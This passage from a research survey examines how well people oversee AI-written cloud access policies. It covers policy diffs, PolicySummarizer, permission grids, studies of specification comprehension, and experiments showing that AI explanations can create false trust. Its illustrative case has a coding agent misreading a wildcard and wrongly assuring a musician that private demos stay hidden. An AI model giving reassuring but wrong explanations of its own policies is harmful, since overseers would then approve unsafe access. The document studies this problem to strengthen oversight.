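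AWS's comparison tool for Cedar policies is a little more specific. It prints a row for each combination of user type, action and resource type, and labels the new version equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In the photo-sharing example, the rows for viewing and commenting are both labeled "Less Permissive". From this, the developer can see which actions to examine, but not that the problem affects owners of private photos.

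A verdict of "more permissive" is also unhelpful when the purpose of an update is to add access. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, make this point about AWS's inadvertent change to its support policy in December 2021. Any correct comparison would have called the new version more permissive, whether or not it included the mistaken permission to read stored files. Their tool, Quacky, counts the allowed requests instead, for resource names of up to 100 characters:

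| Version of the support policy (simplified) | Actions | Allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| Update, with the mistaken permission | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Update, without the mistaken permission | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Removing the mistaken permission lowers the total by about 20%. The paper describes the permission's effect as almost an order of magnitude, which these figures don't support. Removing a less important permission instead leaves the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, so the totals do show which permission is more powerful. But the intended additions had already multiplied the total by more than 10⁶⁶, so an overseer looking at these totals would hardly have noticed the mistake. In the real case, a bot published the change on GitHub, and people there recognized the permission by name.

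Counts can mislead in simpler cases too. Eiers and colleagues report that one policy, meant for a small set of users, allows 83.9 billion user IDs of up to 20 characters. Nearly all of these come from combining one role's ID with every possible ending of up to six characters. Raising the 20-character limit would make the count for the same policy much larger.

### PolicySummarizer

PolicySummarizer describes the files that a policy opens. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, combine exact computation with a language model, because the exact result is usually unreadable. The tool works in five steps:

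1. It translates the policy into a formula and builds an automaton from it. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a name one character at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. This one accepts exactly the names of the resources that the policy opens.
2. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a written pattern that matches the same names. It does this by removing the machine's internal states one by one and combining the paths between them.
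3. It generates random names that fit the exact pattern. In the experiments, samples of about 1,000 names gave the most accurate summaries.
4. It gives these names to a language model and asks for a simpler pattern.
5. It measures how closely the simple pattern matches the exact one. If the score reaches a threshold set by the user, the tool returns the simple pattern. Otherwise it returns the exact one.

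For the musician's policy, the exact pattern fills many lines, because it spells out the possible characters one by one. From the sample names, the model produced

`(mp3s/A1/.*\.mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*\.txt)`

Here `.*` stands for any characters, `\.` is an ordinary dot and `|` means "or". This pattern matches the exact one perfectly and no longer contains the double negative. Vatsa and colleagues use sample names because, in their experiments, models handled the exact pattern's complicated syntax poorly.

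The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names that fit both patterns divided by the number that fit at least one:

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

X and Y are the sets of names that fit each pattern. If a policy allows access to nine files and the summary describes those nine and one more, the score is 9/10, or 0.9. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

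Since both sets are usually infinite, the tool counts only names of up to 100 characters, using 95 printable characters. If the model had made the same mistake as the agent and written a pattern for `mp3s/A*/*.mp3`, its set would contain all the right names but also thousands of times as many wrong ones, and the score would be about 0.0002. The threshold would catch this error, but a pattern with a high score can still be seriously wrong.

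In the 2025 experiments, Vatsa and colleagues summarized 41 policies from AWS user forums with Claude Sonnet 4, keeping the best of three attempts for each. The average score was 0.89 and the average time 18.58 seconds. When they had a solver list 1,000 allowed requests and gave those to the same model, the average score was 0.322. Nothing makes a solver choose varied examples, which may explain the lower score.

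An average of 0.89 could mean that most summaries are slightly wrong or that a few are very wrong. A summary with a very low score does little harm, because the tool rejects it at any reasonable threshold and returns the exact pattern instead. That pattern is practically unreadable, but the overseer is much better off with it than with a wrong summary.

A slightly wrong summary may still reach the overseer, depending on the threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 1, the tool would accept only summaries that agree with the exact pattern on every name it counts, though they could still differ from the pattern on longer names.

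PolicySummarizer can also describe an access diff, by applying the same steps to the requests that only the new policy allows and then to those that only the old one allows. In a small test of AI-written policies in the 2025 paper, Claude rewrote the 41 forum policies, and five of the new versions weren't equivalent to the originals. For four of those five, the descriptions of the differences scored 1.

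The tool's main limitation is that it describes only resources. The musician's summary leaves out that the policy allows everyone to read the files and nobody to delete them. Vatsa and colleagues say the same method could summarize actions or principals. But separate summaries wouldn't show who can do what to which resources. If a policy allowed the public to read songs and delete lyrics, one summary would list songs and lyrics and another would list reading and deleting. The overseer couldn't tell from these whether the public could delete the songs.

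### Which output suits which overseer?

| | Findings | Access diff | PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covers every allowed request, sometimes along with denied ones | Covers every change if computed in both directions | Covers the names of reachable resources, exactly or above a threshold |
| Length | One statement per finding | From one word to a long list | Often one line, but many if the tool falls back on the exact pattern |
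| What the reader must know | Which people, accounts and networks to trust | What the old policy allowed and what the change was for | How to read a regular expression and what the files are called |

Findings are most useful for a bucket that a company shares with a few partners, where the main concern is who has access. They would help the musician very little, because everyone is supposed to have access and the mistake is in which files they can read. PolicySummarizer's pattern describes those files, but the musician would spot the mistake only if they could read the pattern and remembered the demos in a subfolder.

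An access diff is usually the shortest way to review an agent's edit, and it would show the change from `A1` to `A*`. But it shows only what changed, so it misses mistakes that were already in the old policy. The demos in `mp3s/A1/unreleased/` were public before the edit, so the diff would not include them.

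## Do people judge policies better with computed summaries than without them?

People judged policies better with computed summaries in the most direct test so far. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 people to review policies, first from the raw text and then with PolicySummarizer's output. On the hardest question, 39.0% answered correctly from the text and 92.7% with the tool. The design of the experiment leaves the true size of the improvement uncertain, and older experiments with other kinds of display had more mixed results.

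### The PolicySummarizer experiment

The researchers recruited graduate students and current or former software engineers through academic and software engineering networks. The participants took an anonymous online survey and were not paid. On average, they rated their experience with AWS at 3.07 out of 5 and with IAM at 3.05.

Each participant played a security auditor in two tasks. In the audit task, they read a policy with several narrow statements, which were decoys, and one wildcard statement that allowed access to every S3 bucket. For example, a policy like this might allow reading this year's reports, then last year's, then everything. Participants had to list all the paths the policy allowed and name one allowed path outside the reports bucket.

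In the change task, participants had to compare two versions of a policy and list which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The versions were semantically equivalent, so the right answer for both was "none". The researchers designed both scenarios to reproduce common mistakes in policy review, so the results aren't evidence about agent-written policies.

| Question | Correct from raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer | p-value |
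|---|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 25 of 41 (61.0%) | 41 of 41 (100%) | < 0.001 |
| Name an open path outside the reports bucket | 29 of 41 (70.7%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) | 0.180 |
| List the paths added | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 39 of 41 (95.1%) | < 0.001 |
| List the paths removed | 16 of 41 (39.0%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which compares the number of people who went from wrong to right with the number who went from right to wrong. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the second question would occur about 18% of the time, so the gain on that question could be due to chance.

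Participants also worked faster with the tool. Average time fell from 146.8 to 108.2 seconds on the audit task and from 185.8 to 105.7 seconds on the change task. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 5.17 to 3.27 on a seven-point scale, and their confidence on the change task rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5. Thirty-six of the 41 participants preferred the tool to the raw text.

The raw-text results are useful on their own because few researchers have measured how often people misjudge a policy. Twelve of the 41 participants couldn't name any open path outside the reports bucket, although every such path was open. An overseer who made that mistake could approve a policy that exposes all of an organization's stored files. On the change task, more than half answered incorrectly, many because they inferred changes from the new wording.

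### How much of the gain could be practice?

Every participant answered each question twice about the same policy, first from the raw text and then with PolicySummarizer's output. Vatsa and colleagues chose this order because seeing the output first would have revealed the answers. But people may do better the second time simply because they have already studied the policy, so the researchers treat the response times as secondary evidence.

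The researchers also estimate how much practice could have raised accuracy. On the question about an outside path, 12 people were wrong at first, and the number of correct answers later rose by six. The researchers attribute this whole gain to practice and assume that practice would also correct half of the initial errors on the other questions. At first, 16 people failed to list the full scope. At that rate, practice would have corrected eight of them and raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 33, but the actual number was 41. To explain the results on all three remaining questions, practice would have had to correct at least 88% of the errors.

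However, the rate of one half is a net figure. McNemar's test depends only on the people whose answers changed. A net gain of six produces a p-value of 0.180 only if ten people went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. So ten of the 12 people who were wrong at first corrected themselves, and four of the 29 who were right made a new mistake. If practice had the same two effects on the question about the full scope, the expected total would be

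$$25\times\frac{25}{29}+16\times\frac{10}{12}\approx 35$$

| Question | Correct from raw text | Expected from practice, by the researchers' rate | Expected from practice, by both rates | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scope | 25 | 33 | about 35 | 41 |
| Paths added | 18 | 29.5 | about 35 | 39 |
| Paths removed | 16 | 28.5 | about 35 | 38 |

The totals with the tool are still higher, but by three to six people instead of eight to ten. Both estimates are based on only a few people, and they probably exaggerate the effect of practice, because participants could see the tool's output when they corrected their answers. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but it could explain much of it.

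To separate the two effects without giving away the answers, the researchers could have prepared two equally difficult policies for each task. Half the participants would have used the tool only on the first policy and half only on the second, so nobody would have seen the same policy twice.

### Understanding a summary or copying it

With PolicySummarizer, all 41 participants listed the full scope correctly, but six failed to name an open path outside the reports bucket. The tool outputs a description of the scope, so participants could answer the first question by copying it. To answer the second, they had to apply the description to a particular path. The 100% score on the first question may therefore overstate how well they understood the policy.

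Participants could also copy the answers in the change task, because the tool had already computed that nothing had changed. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no equivalence check would have been enough for this task. They included the task to test whether summaries help people interpret changes, and point out that their tool also describes the difference when policies aren't equivalent.

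But the experiment didn't include any such policies. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the gain of more than 50 percentage points as an improvement in "fault detection", although the change that participants reviewed contained no fault. The participants' mistakes were therefore false alarms, which can block a harmless cleanup but don't let a security hole through. An experiment on access diffs would also need edits like the one from `A1` to `A*` in the musician's policy, where the wanted change hides an unwanted one.

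The wording of the task could also have contributed to the false alarms, because someone asked to list the paths that became accessible may expect there to be some.

No participant saw a wrong summary either. In the same paper's benchmark of 546 AWS policies, the best of the model's five attempts at a simplified pattern matched the exact pattern perfectly for 497. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, users would have seen four slightly wrong patterns. A threshold of 1 would have excluded those, but the tool would have returned the exact pattern for the other 49 policies. The exact pattern for the musician's policy has more than 4,000 characters. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice an error in a short summary or be able to use a pattern that long.

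### Permission grids

Researchers tried a similar idea with file permissions in the 2000s. The Expandable Grid is a display for Windows XP with users and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. Each cell contains four squares, for reading, writing, executing and deleting. Green means allowed, red means denied and yellow means a mixture at lower levels of the hierarchy. According to *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS at Purdue University, the grid shows the combined effect of all the rules, so users don't have to work out how they interact.

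*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports a test with 36 people in which the grid far outperformed the standard Windows dialog. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009), a talk by one of the researchers, gives the accuracy on nine types of task, each in a small and a large version. The grid group did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, did worse in three and tied in two. In the comparison with the largest gap, everyone in the grid group succeeded, compared with only 6% of the dialog group.

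Bauer points out in the talk that that experiment changed both the display and the method for resolving conflicts between rules. With the grid, the most recent rule wins, whereas Windows sometimes lets a denial win. The benefit could have come from the display, the method or both.

In another experiment, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (*Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, 2009) recruited 54 students in technical subjects, none of whom had been a system administrator. The students managed files for an imaginary music department with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. One group of 18 used the standard dialog and another used the grid, both with Windows' rules. A third group used the grid with a "specificity" rule, under which a rule about one person overrides a rule about a group, and a denial takes precedence only if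 neither rule is more specific.

In one task, a teaching assistant named Jana needed to read and edit a handout. She belonged to one group that was allowed access and another that was denied it, and in Windows the denial took precedence. Many participants added a rule that gave Jana herself access, but this had no effect. They had to change the rule for the denied group or remove Jana from it. Many who used the dialog assumed they had succeeded, because the page showing a person's actual permissions was three clicks away.

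| Task | Dialog, Windows' rules | Grid, Windows' rules | Grid, specificity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles joins a group with a denial but keeps his access | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Kent: like Charles, but he must lose access | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Lance leaves a group and must lose access | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| Adria: like Lance, but she must have access | 39% | 83% | 61% |
| Jana gets access despite a group's denial | 44% | 11% | 89% |
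| Pablo: same structure as Jana | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| All six tasks | 33.3% | 41.7% | 70.4% |

Changing the conflict rule raised accuracy by 28.7 percentage points, while the grid alone raised it by 8.4. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), a later publication of the same research, reports that the choice of rule made a significant difference in five of the six tasks.

Comparing the two groups that used Windows' rules comes closest to testing the effect of adding a summary to an existing policy. Participants completed 45 of 108 tasks correctly with the grid and 36 of 108 with the dialog, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice can't explain the difference, because each group contained different people, but it is far smaller than the gains in the PolicySummarizer experiment.

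The overall figure combines tasks with very different results. In one task, Lance had left his job as head teaching assistant and was supposed to lose access to every file in an administrative folder. A rule denied him access to the folder, but a group he still belonged to had access to the gradebook inside it. Windows gives a rule on a file priority over a rule on its folder, so Lance could still open the gradebook. Seven of the 18 people using the grid completed this task correctly, compared with none of the 18 using the dialog. The grid helped people notice access that should have been removed, although most still failed.

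On the tasks about Jana and Pablo, the grid group did worse than the dialog group, probably because the grid's design encouraged people to click a red square to turn it green, but under Windows' rules it stayed red. The grid correctly showed that Jana had no access but didn't show which rule to change. That omission matters less for an overseer who only approves or rejects policies than for someone who has to fix them. Reeder and colleagues scored finished edits, so some participants may have understood the permissions and still failed the task.

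AWS can't offer its customers the specificity rule without changing what their existing policies mean, and the rule has a drawback. In Kent's task, a new denial for his group was supposed to end his access, but his personal permission overrode it, and half of the participants using the specificity rule failed the task. The deny-overrides rule in AWS policies prevents that mistake, but it causes more cases like Charles and Jana, where a denial blocks someone who should have access.

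### Checking formal specifications

A policy is one kind of formal specification, a set of requirements written in a logical notation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what such a specification guarantees in *STL*. They showed 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy, then asked them whether every plan that met the specification would win the game.

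Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They received $5, plus $0.67 for each correct answer and a $25 bonus for the best score. An overseer judging a policy has a similar task, because the policy is acceptable only if every request it allows is acceptable.

On average, participants answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Half of the specifications in the question pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, even for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose.

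Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between these formats. The English version replaced the symbols with words, but readers still had to work out how the requirements combined, much as they do with the AWS console's policy summary. PolicySummarizer and the permission grid work this out for the reader, which may be why they had more effect than a change of notation.

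People who knew more about formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak (0.279). Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. In the PolicySummarizer experiment, by contrast, people reviewing the change from raw text had low confidence on average. Overseers may therefore not always feel unsure when they misjudge a policy.

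Siu and colleagues review earlier experiments, which tested only people with some training. In one, students in a course on specifications recognized symbols correctly 89% of the time and interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time, but were correct only 63% of the time on incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the papers' own authors.

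The capture-the-flag specifications were about movement over time, which is harder to reason about than a single access request, so the 45% figure is not an estimate of how often people judge access policies correctly. The bias towards "valid" is more worrying, because an overseer with the same bias would approve unsafe policies.

### Reading a solver's examples

An overseer can easily draw the wrong lesson from a single counterexample. The solver picks it arbitrarily, so researchers have proposed choosing a minimal example, which contains nothing that could be left out, or a maximal one, which contains as much as possible. Other tools show why a fact must hold, or which requirements conflict when no example exists.

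Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) tested these kinds of output on students in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, which they describe as preliminary work. They found that the output was often misleading, and that the properties that made it mathematically attractive caused the confusion. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports a series of online experiments in which minimal counterexamples helped people in some cases and harmed them in others. Both projects studied tools that find examples for logical specifications in general, so the results may not apply fully to access policies.

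A minimal example could mislead the musician. When the agent changes `A1` to `A*` in the musician's policy, the shortest name that becomes accessible is `mp3s/A/.mp3`. The musician has no such file and could dismiss the warning as a technicality. A longer name, `mp3s/Archive/unreleased/demo.mp3`, would be much harder to ignore.

A tool could also show what remains private. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, note that tools usually show one fitting example at a time, and they draw on cognitive science to argue that negative information is valuable too. For the musician, a tool could show the archived demo as newly public next to `mp3s/B1/single.mp3`, which is still private. Seeing both files would give a better idea of where the new boundary lies than seeing only one.

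### Which mistakes does a summary remove?

Unaided readers often judge a person's access by one rule and overlook another that changes it. CERIAS gives the example of a Windows user named wesley, who can write to a file because he belongs to a group that can, although his own entry appears to let him only read it. CERIAS reports that many policy authors misread this case. The wildcard in the PolicySummarizer audit caused a similar mistake, which a computed summary largely prevents by combining the rules.

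Readers also judge rules by their wording instead of their effect. Siu and colleagues describe research on a "matching bias", in which trained computer scientists treated a rule as relevant because it shared words with the case they were considering, even when the rule didn't apply. The same bias could mislead a reader of the musician's policy, which names the songs only in its Deny statement. It may also explain why so many people thought rewording a policy had changed its effect. Summaries and access diffs help because readers don't need the original wording to understand them.

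Neither kind of aid helps much when a reader misunderstands how the policy resolves conflicts between rules. A participant who thought that a personal permission would override a group's denial could see from the grid that Jana still had no access, but not why. To see why, an overseer needs a tool that identifies the deciding rule.

People also still have trouble applying a general description to a particular case, as did the six who couldn't name an outside path. A list of sample requests with their verdicts might help more than a pattern if the samples are well chosen, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

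A display can also cause mistakes if it has no place for something important. *SoK*, a review of 49 publications (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023), describes a form for writing policies that has no field for conditions. An administrator who wants Bob to use a computer only from 9 to 5 might leave out the hours and give him access at all times. Similarly, PolicySummarizer's current output doesn't show whether a policy limits access to certain hours.

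### Readers of AI-written policies

Only one of these experiments compared people's judgments of AI-written policies. Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 readers excerpts from policies produced by AutoCedar and by a model working directly from the requirements. Each reader made seven judgments. For each one, they saw the relevant requirements, an access request and the two excerpts, labeled A and B in random order. They then chose the excerpt that handled the request better, or answered "tie" or "neither".

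| Scenario | Preferred AutoCedar |
|---|---|
| Hospital records | 52 of 56 (92.9%) |
| Conflicts over grades in a gradebook | 30 of 42 (71.4%) |
| Both | 82 of 98 (83.7%) |

Readers preferred the directly generated policy in eight cases and chose a tie or neither in the other eight. They said they liked policies with explicit limits, such as rules about sensitive fields or about which patient a user represents. They criticized broad permissions and information missing from the schema.

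These are sensible reasons for a preference, but the researchers didn't ask readers whether each policy would allow the request, so they couldn't count correct verdicts. For example, a reader considering the producer's request to download an embargoed track might prefer a policy because it contains a rule about embargoes, without checking what the rule does. If the rule forbade downloads "unless the track is under embargo", it would allow downloads of embargoed tracks and block all others, yet the policy would still seem more thorough than one that never mentioned embargoes.

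AutoCedar's policy for the hospital scenario was much better, judging by the earlier test on hospital requests, so a reader who just preferred the more detailed policy would usually have chosen well. A harder test would use policies that look careful but are wrong, such as the 19 AutoCedar policies that passed every check in the 200-case test but didn't match the reference. Readers could also notice that one policy lacked a condition by seeing it in the other, whereas an overseer usually has only one draft.

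Monteiro and Das (2026), in *Sketch-Based Access Control*, involve people more closely in writing the policy. A user draws who should have access to what, and an AI model turns the drawing into structured rules, points out risks and ambiguities, and then presents short scenarios that test the policy's limits. Fourteen people tried the system with access decisions from their own lives. Monteiro and Das report that it helped participants turn vague preferences into more complete policies and notice gaps they hadn't anticipated.

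Those findings concern how well the policies came to match what people wanted, not how often people correctly predicted what a policy would do. A user may be satisfied with a policy after several rounds of revision and still be wrong about what it permits in a case that none of the scenarios covered.

So none of these experiments measured how accurately people can judge what an agent-written policy allows, with or without a computed summary. The results on other policies probably carry over in part, because deny rules and wildcards work the same way whoever writes them. But the wildcard in the PolicySummarizer audit opened every bucket, which is far more obvious than a model writing `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. An overseer could overlook the model's error even in an exact summary.

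Monteiro and Das's system already has most of what a comprehension test would need. It shows users sample scenarios, such as a guest trying to use the front camera at 11 p.m., with the expected verdict (allow, deny or ambiguous). If users had to predict the verdict before seeing it, researchers could count how often they were right about rules that an AI had written for them.

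## How reliable are plain-language explanations written by AI models?

AI models describe what a policy is about much more reliably than they determine which requests it allows. In an experiment by Vatsa and colleagues, the best model rebuilt 93.7% of policies correctly from its own explanations of them, but judged only 67.9% of individual access requests correctly. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

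### What the explanation is based on

A model that explains a policy from its text has to work out itself how the rules combine. It can misread an element such as NotResource, overlook a Deny statement, or lose details by making the text easier to read. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn formal rules into reports for managers, instructing it to avoid technical terms and explain the business logic. But technical terms often carry distinctions that matter. For example, if a policy lets band members download any track and lets fans stream released ones, the summary "Band members and fans can enjoy the released music" is easy to read but omits that fans can't download the tracks and that the band can also download unreleased ones.

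A model can instead restate a solver's result. The solver has already combined the rules, so only the restatement can go wrong. Vatsa and colleagues tested this by having a model write a simple pattern describing the files that a policy change made accessible. Of 340 valid patterns, 298 matched the solver's result exactly and 25 scored zero, meaning they were almost entirely wrong. PolicySummarizer can measure how accurate a pattern is and reject bad ones, but an English sentence is much harder to compare with a policy.

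A program can also explain a rule without an AI model, by inserting the rule's parts into a fixed sentence such as "[who] may [do what] to [which resource] if [condition]". The same rule always produces the same sentence. The sentence can still mislead if the template leaves something out, or if the system doesn't enforce the rule as described.

In the system described in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), an English explanation can match the recorded rule but not what the software enforces. A model turns written requirements into rules, and a template writes each rule back in English, including any condition. But the Policy Machine, the engine from the US standards agency NIST that enforces the policy, can't check conditions. The ordinary version of the exported policy keeps conditions only as comments, so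 the engine grants 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) even when the conditions stated in the English sentences aren't met. Habib and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter version, which leaves conditional permissions out of the engine and has the application check them.

### A good explanation with one mistake

Suppose a model reads the musician's policy and writes this explanation:

> Anyone can download the songs stored directly in `mp3s/A1` and the lyrics stored directly in `lyrics/A1`. Everything else stays private, including other albums, contracts and files in subfolders. The policy doesn't let anyone upload or delete files.

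| Claim | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The public can read songs directly in `mp3s/A1` | Yes |
| The public can read lyrics directly in `lyrics/A1` | Yes |
| Other albums and contracts are private | Yes |
| Files in subfolders are private | No, because the public can read `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3` |
| The policy doesn't allow uploading or deleting | Yes |

The explanation gets the double negative right, which is the hardest part of the policy, so a reader has good reason to trust the rest. But it is wrong about the asterisk, which does not stop at a slash. This mistake falsely reassures the musician, who might have wondered about the demos without the explanation.

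### The round-trip experiment

Vatsa and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation contains enough information to rebuild the policy. They used 41 policies from AWS user forums, along with several hundred altered versions of them. For each policy, they asked a model to do four things:

1. Explain the policy completely enough for another person or model to rebuild it.
2. Write a new policy from that explanation alone, in a fresh session.
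3. Explain the new policy.
4. Judge 20 requests against the original policy, of which ten should be allowed and ten denied.

They then used a solver to check whether the two policies were equivalent and a text-comparison program to measure how similar the two explanations were.

| Measure | Range for reasoning models | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two explanations | 90.7–96.0% | 96.0% |
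| Requests judged correctly | 59.1–67.9% | 67.9% |
| Rebuilt policies equivalent to the original | 36.0–93.7% | 93.7% |

Grok 3 could rebuild most policies from their explanations without judging requests well, because rebuilding doesn't require working out what the rules do together. An explanation can describe each rule in turn ("the second statement denies reading everything except..."), and the model can turn each sentence back into the same rule. That explanation would be accurate, but the reader would still have to work out what the double negative means.

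A false explanation can pass the test too, because the same model writes it and rebuilds the policy from it. A model that wrongly treats the asterisk as stopping at a slash could explain `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` as "songs stored directly in `mp3s/A1`", then turn that explanation back into the original pattern. The solver would correctly report that the policies are equivalent, even though the explanation is wrong about the demos. A failed rebuild is also hard to interpret, since the model may have explained the policy correctly and then rebuilt it badly.

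The similarity score is even weaker evidence that an explanation is accurate. The program converts each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its overall meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the texts are about much the same things. Losing a condition hardly changes that, as a simpler version based on word counts shows. Suppose an explanation contains 200 different words, each used once, and a second explanation is identical except that it drops "but only from the company's own office network". The texts share 192 words, so the score is

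$$\frac{192}{\sqrt{200}\times\sqrt{192}}\approx 0.98$$

This score is higher than Grok 3's average, even though the second explanation describes a policy open to the whole internet. The researchers' program would give different scores because it compares meanings rather than word counts, but it also reduces a whole text to one vector, and a short condition can have very little effect on that vector. The score also measures only how similar the explanations are to each other, so two explanations with the same mistake can match perfectly.

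Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations were highly similar, but only 36.0% of its rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals.

Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from February 2025, and newer models are probably much better at judging requests. Some of these newer models did well in the policy-writing tests described earlier, but those tests didn't measure how well the models explain policies.

### One-word explanations of tools

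Explanations can be as short as one word. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads the description of each tool available to an agent and labels the tool's consequences, such as "delete", "spend" or "send". Someone who doesn't know the tools' technical names can then write a rule such as "never delete anything", which works only if the labels are right.

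Three people labeled 120 tools by the actions they perform, including many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, to provide the reference answers. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine Claude's instructions and tested it on the other 100. Claude's labels agreed with the people's on the main action for 90.0% of the tools and on the full set of actions for 69.0%. The full set matters because a tool can have a harmful side effect. If a tool copies files to a new location and deletes the originals, "modify" may be a reasonable main label, but a rule against deleting won't stop the tool unless it is also labeled "delete".

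Yan then simulated a rule against each type of action. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have let through. When the program asked the user about any label with low confidence, the share of tools wrongly let through fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Most of the misses therefore came from labels that the model had assigned with high confidence.

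Some labels also varied between runs. Yan had Claude label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. The clear tools always got the same labels, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels in different runs. The program normally stores and reuses a tool's labels, so users wouldn't know that another run might have produced different ones.

The test set was deliberately hard, so the 14% figure isn't an estimate for tools in general. The test may also have missed some mistakes, because Claude and the three people saw only the tools' descriptions. If a description was misleading, they could have agreed on a label that didn't match what the tool does. Yan concludes that the labeling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and used fixed, checked labels in the experiment with participants.

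### Do wrong explanations persuade people?

A mistake in an explanation does less harm if readers notice it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people notice, using difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

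| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

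Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this only weakly. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by less than four percentage points, and the full reasoning didn't increase it at all. People who saw the full reasoning were also as accurate overall as those who saw both sides. People who saw both sides did accept wrong answers least often, and accepting a wrong answer is the error that would let a security hole go unnoticed. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a difference of seven points.

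The participants' ratings suggest that an explanation can feel helpful without helping. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated the full reasoning as helpful and 35.6% when they rated it as unhelpful, but they were right less often when they rated it as helpful (55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7%). An overseer's feeling that an explanation made a policy clear is therefore weak evidence that they understood the policy.

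According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while showing sources or inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanation.

Explanations can also help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without explanations from a model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. This is compatible with the other results, because people who follow explanations do well when most of the explanations are right. Suppose a model describes 19 of every 20 dangerous policies correctly but calls the other one safe. An overseer who believed every explanation would be right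 95% of the time but would approve every dangerous policy that the model called safe.

None of these experiments used access policies, so their percentages don't show how often a wrong explanation would mislead an overseer. An overseer with a policy engine can check an explanation by trying a request, whereas Palod and colleagues' participants had no means of checking an answer. But a wrong explanation of a policy may be harder to spot than a wrong solution to a physics problem. The solution contains a faulty step that a careful reader might notice, while a statement like "files in subfolders are private" looks equally plausible whether it is true or false.

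### When the author also writes the explanation

A coding agent that drafts a policy will often explain it in the same message. Suppose the musician asks an agent to publish the songs in `mp3s/A1` but not the demos in its subfolder. The agent wrongly assumes that the asterisk doesn't match slashes, so it writes `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` and explains that files in subfolders stay private. The musician approves the policy because the explanation matches the request, but the policy also publishes the demos.

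The explanation in this case describes the policy the agent was trying to write, so comparing it with the request only confirms that the agent understood the request. To learn anything about the policy itself, the musician needs an explanation that someone else derived from the finished policy.

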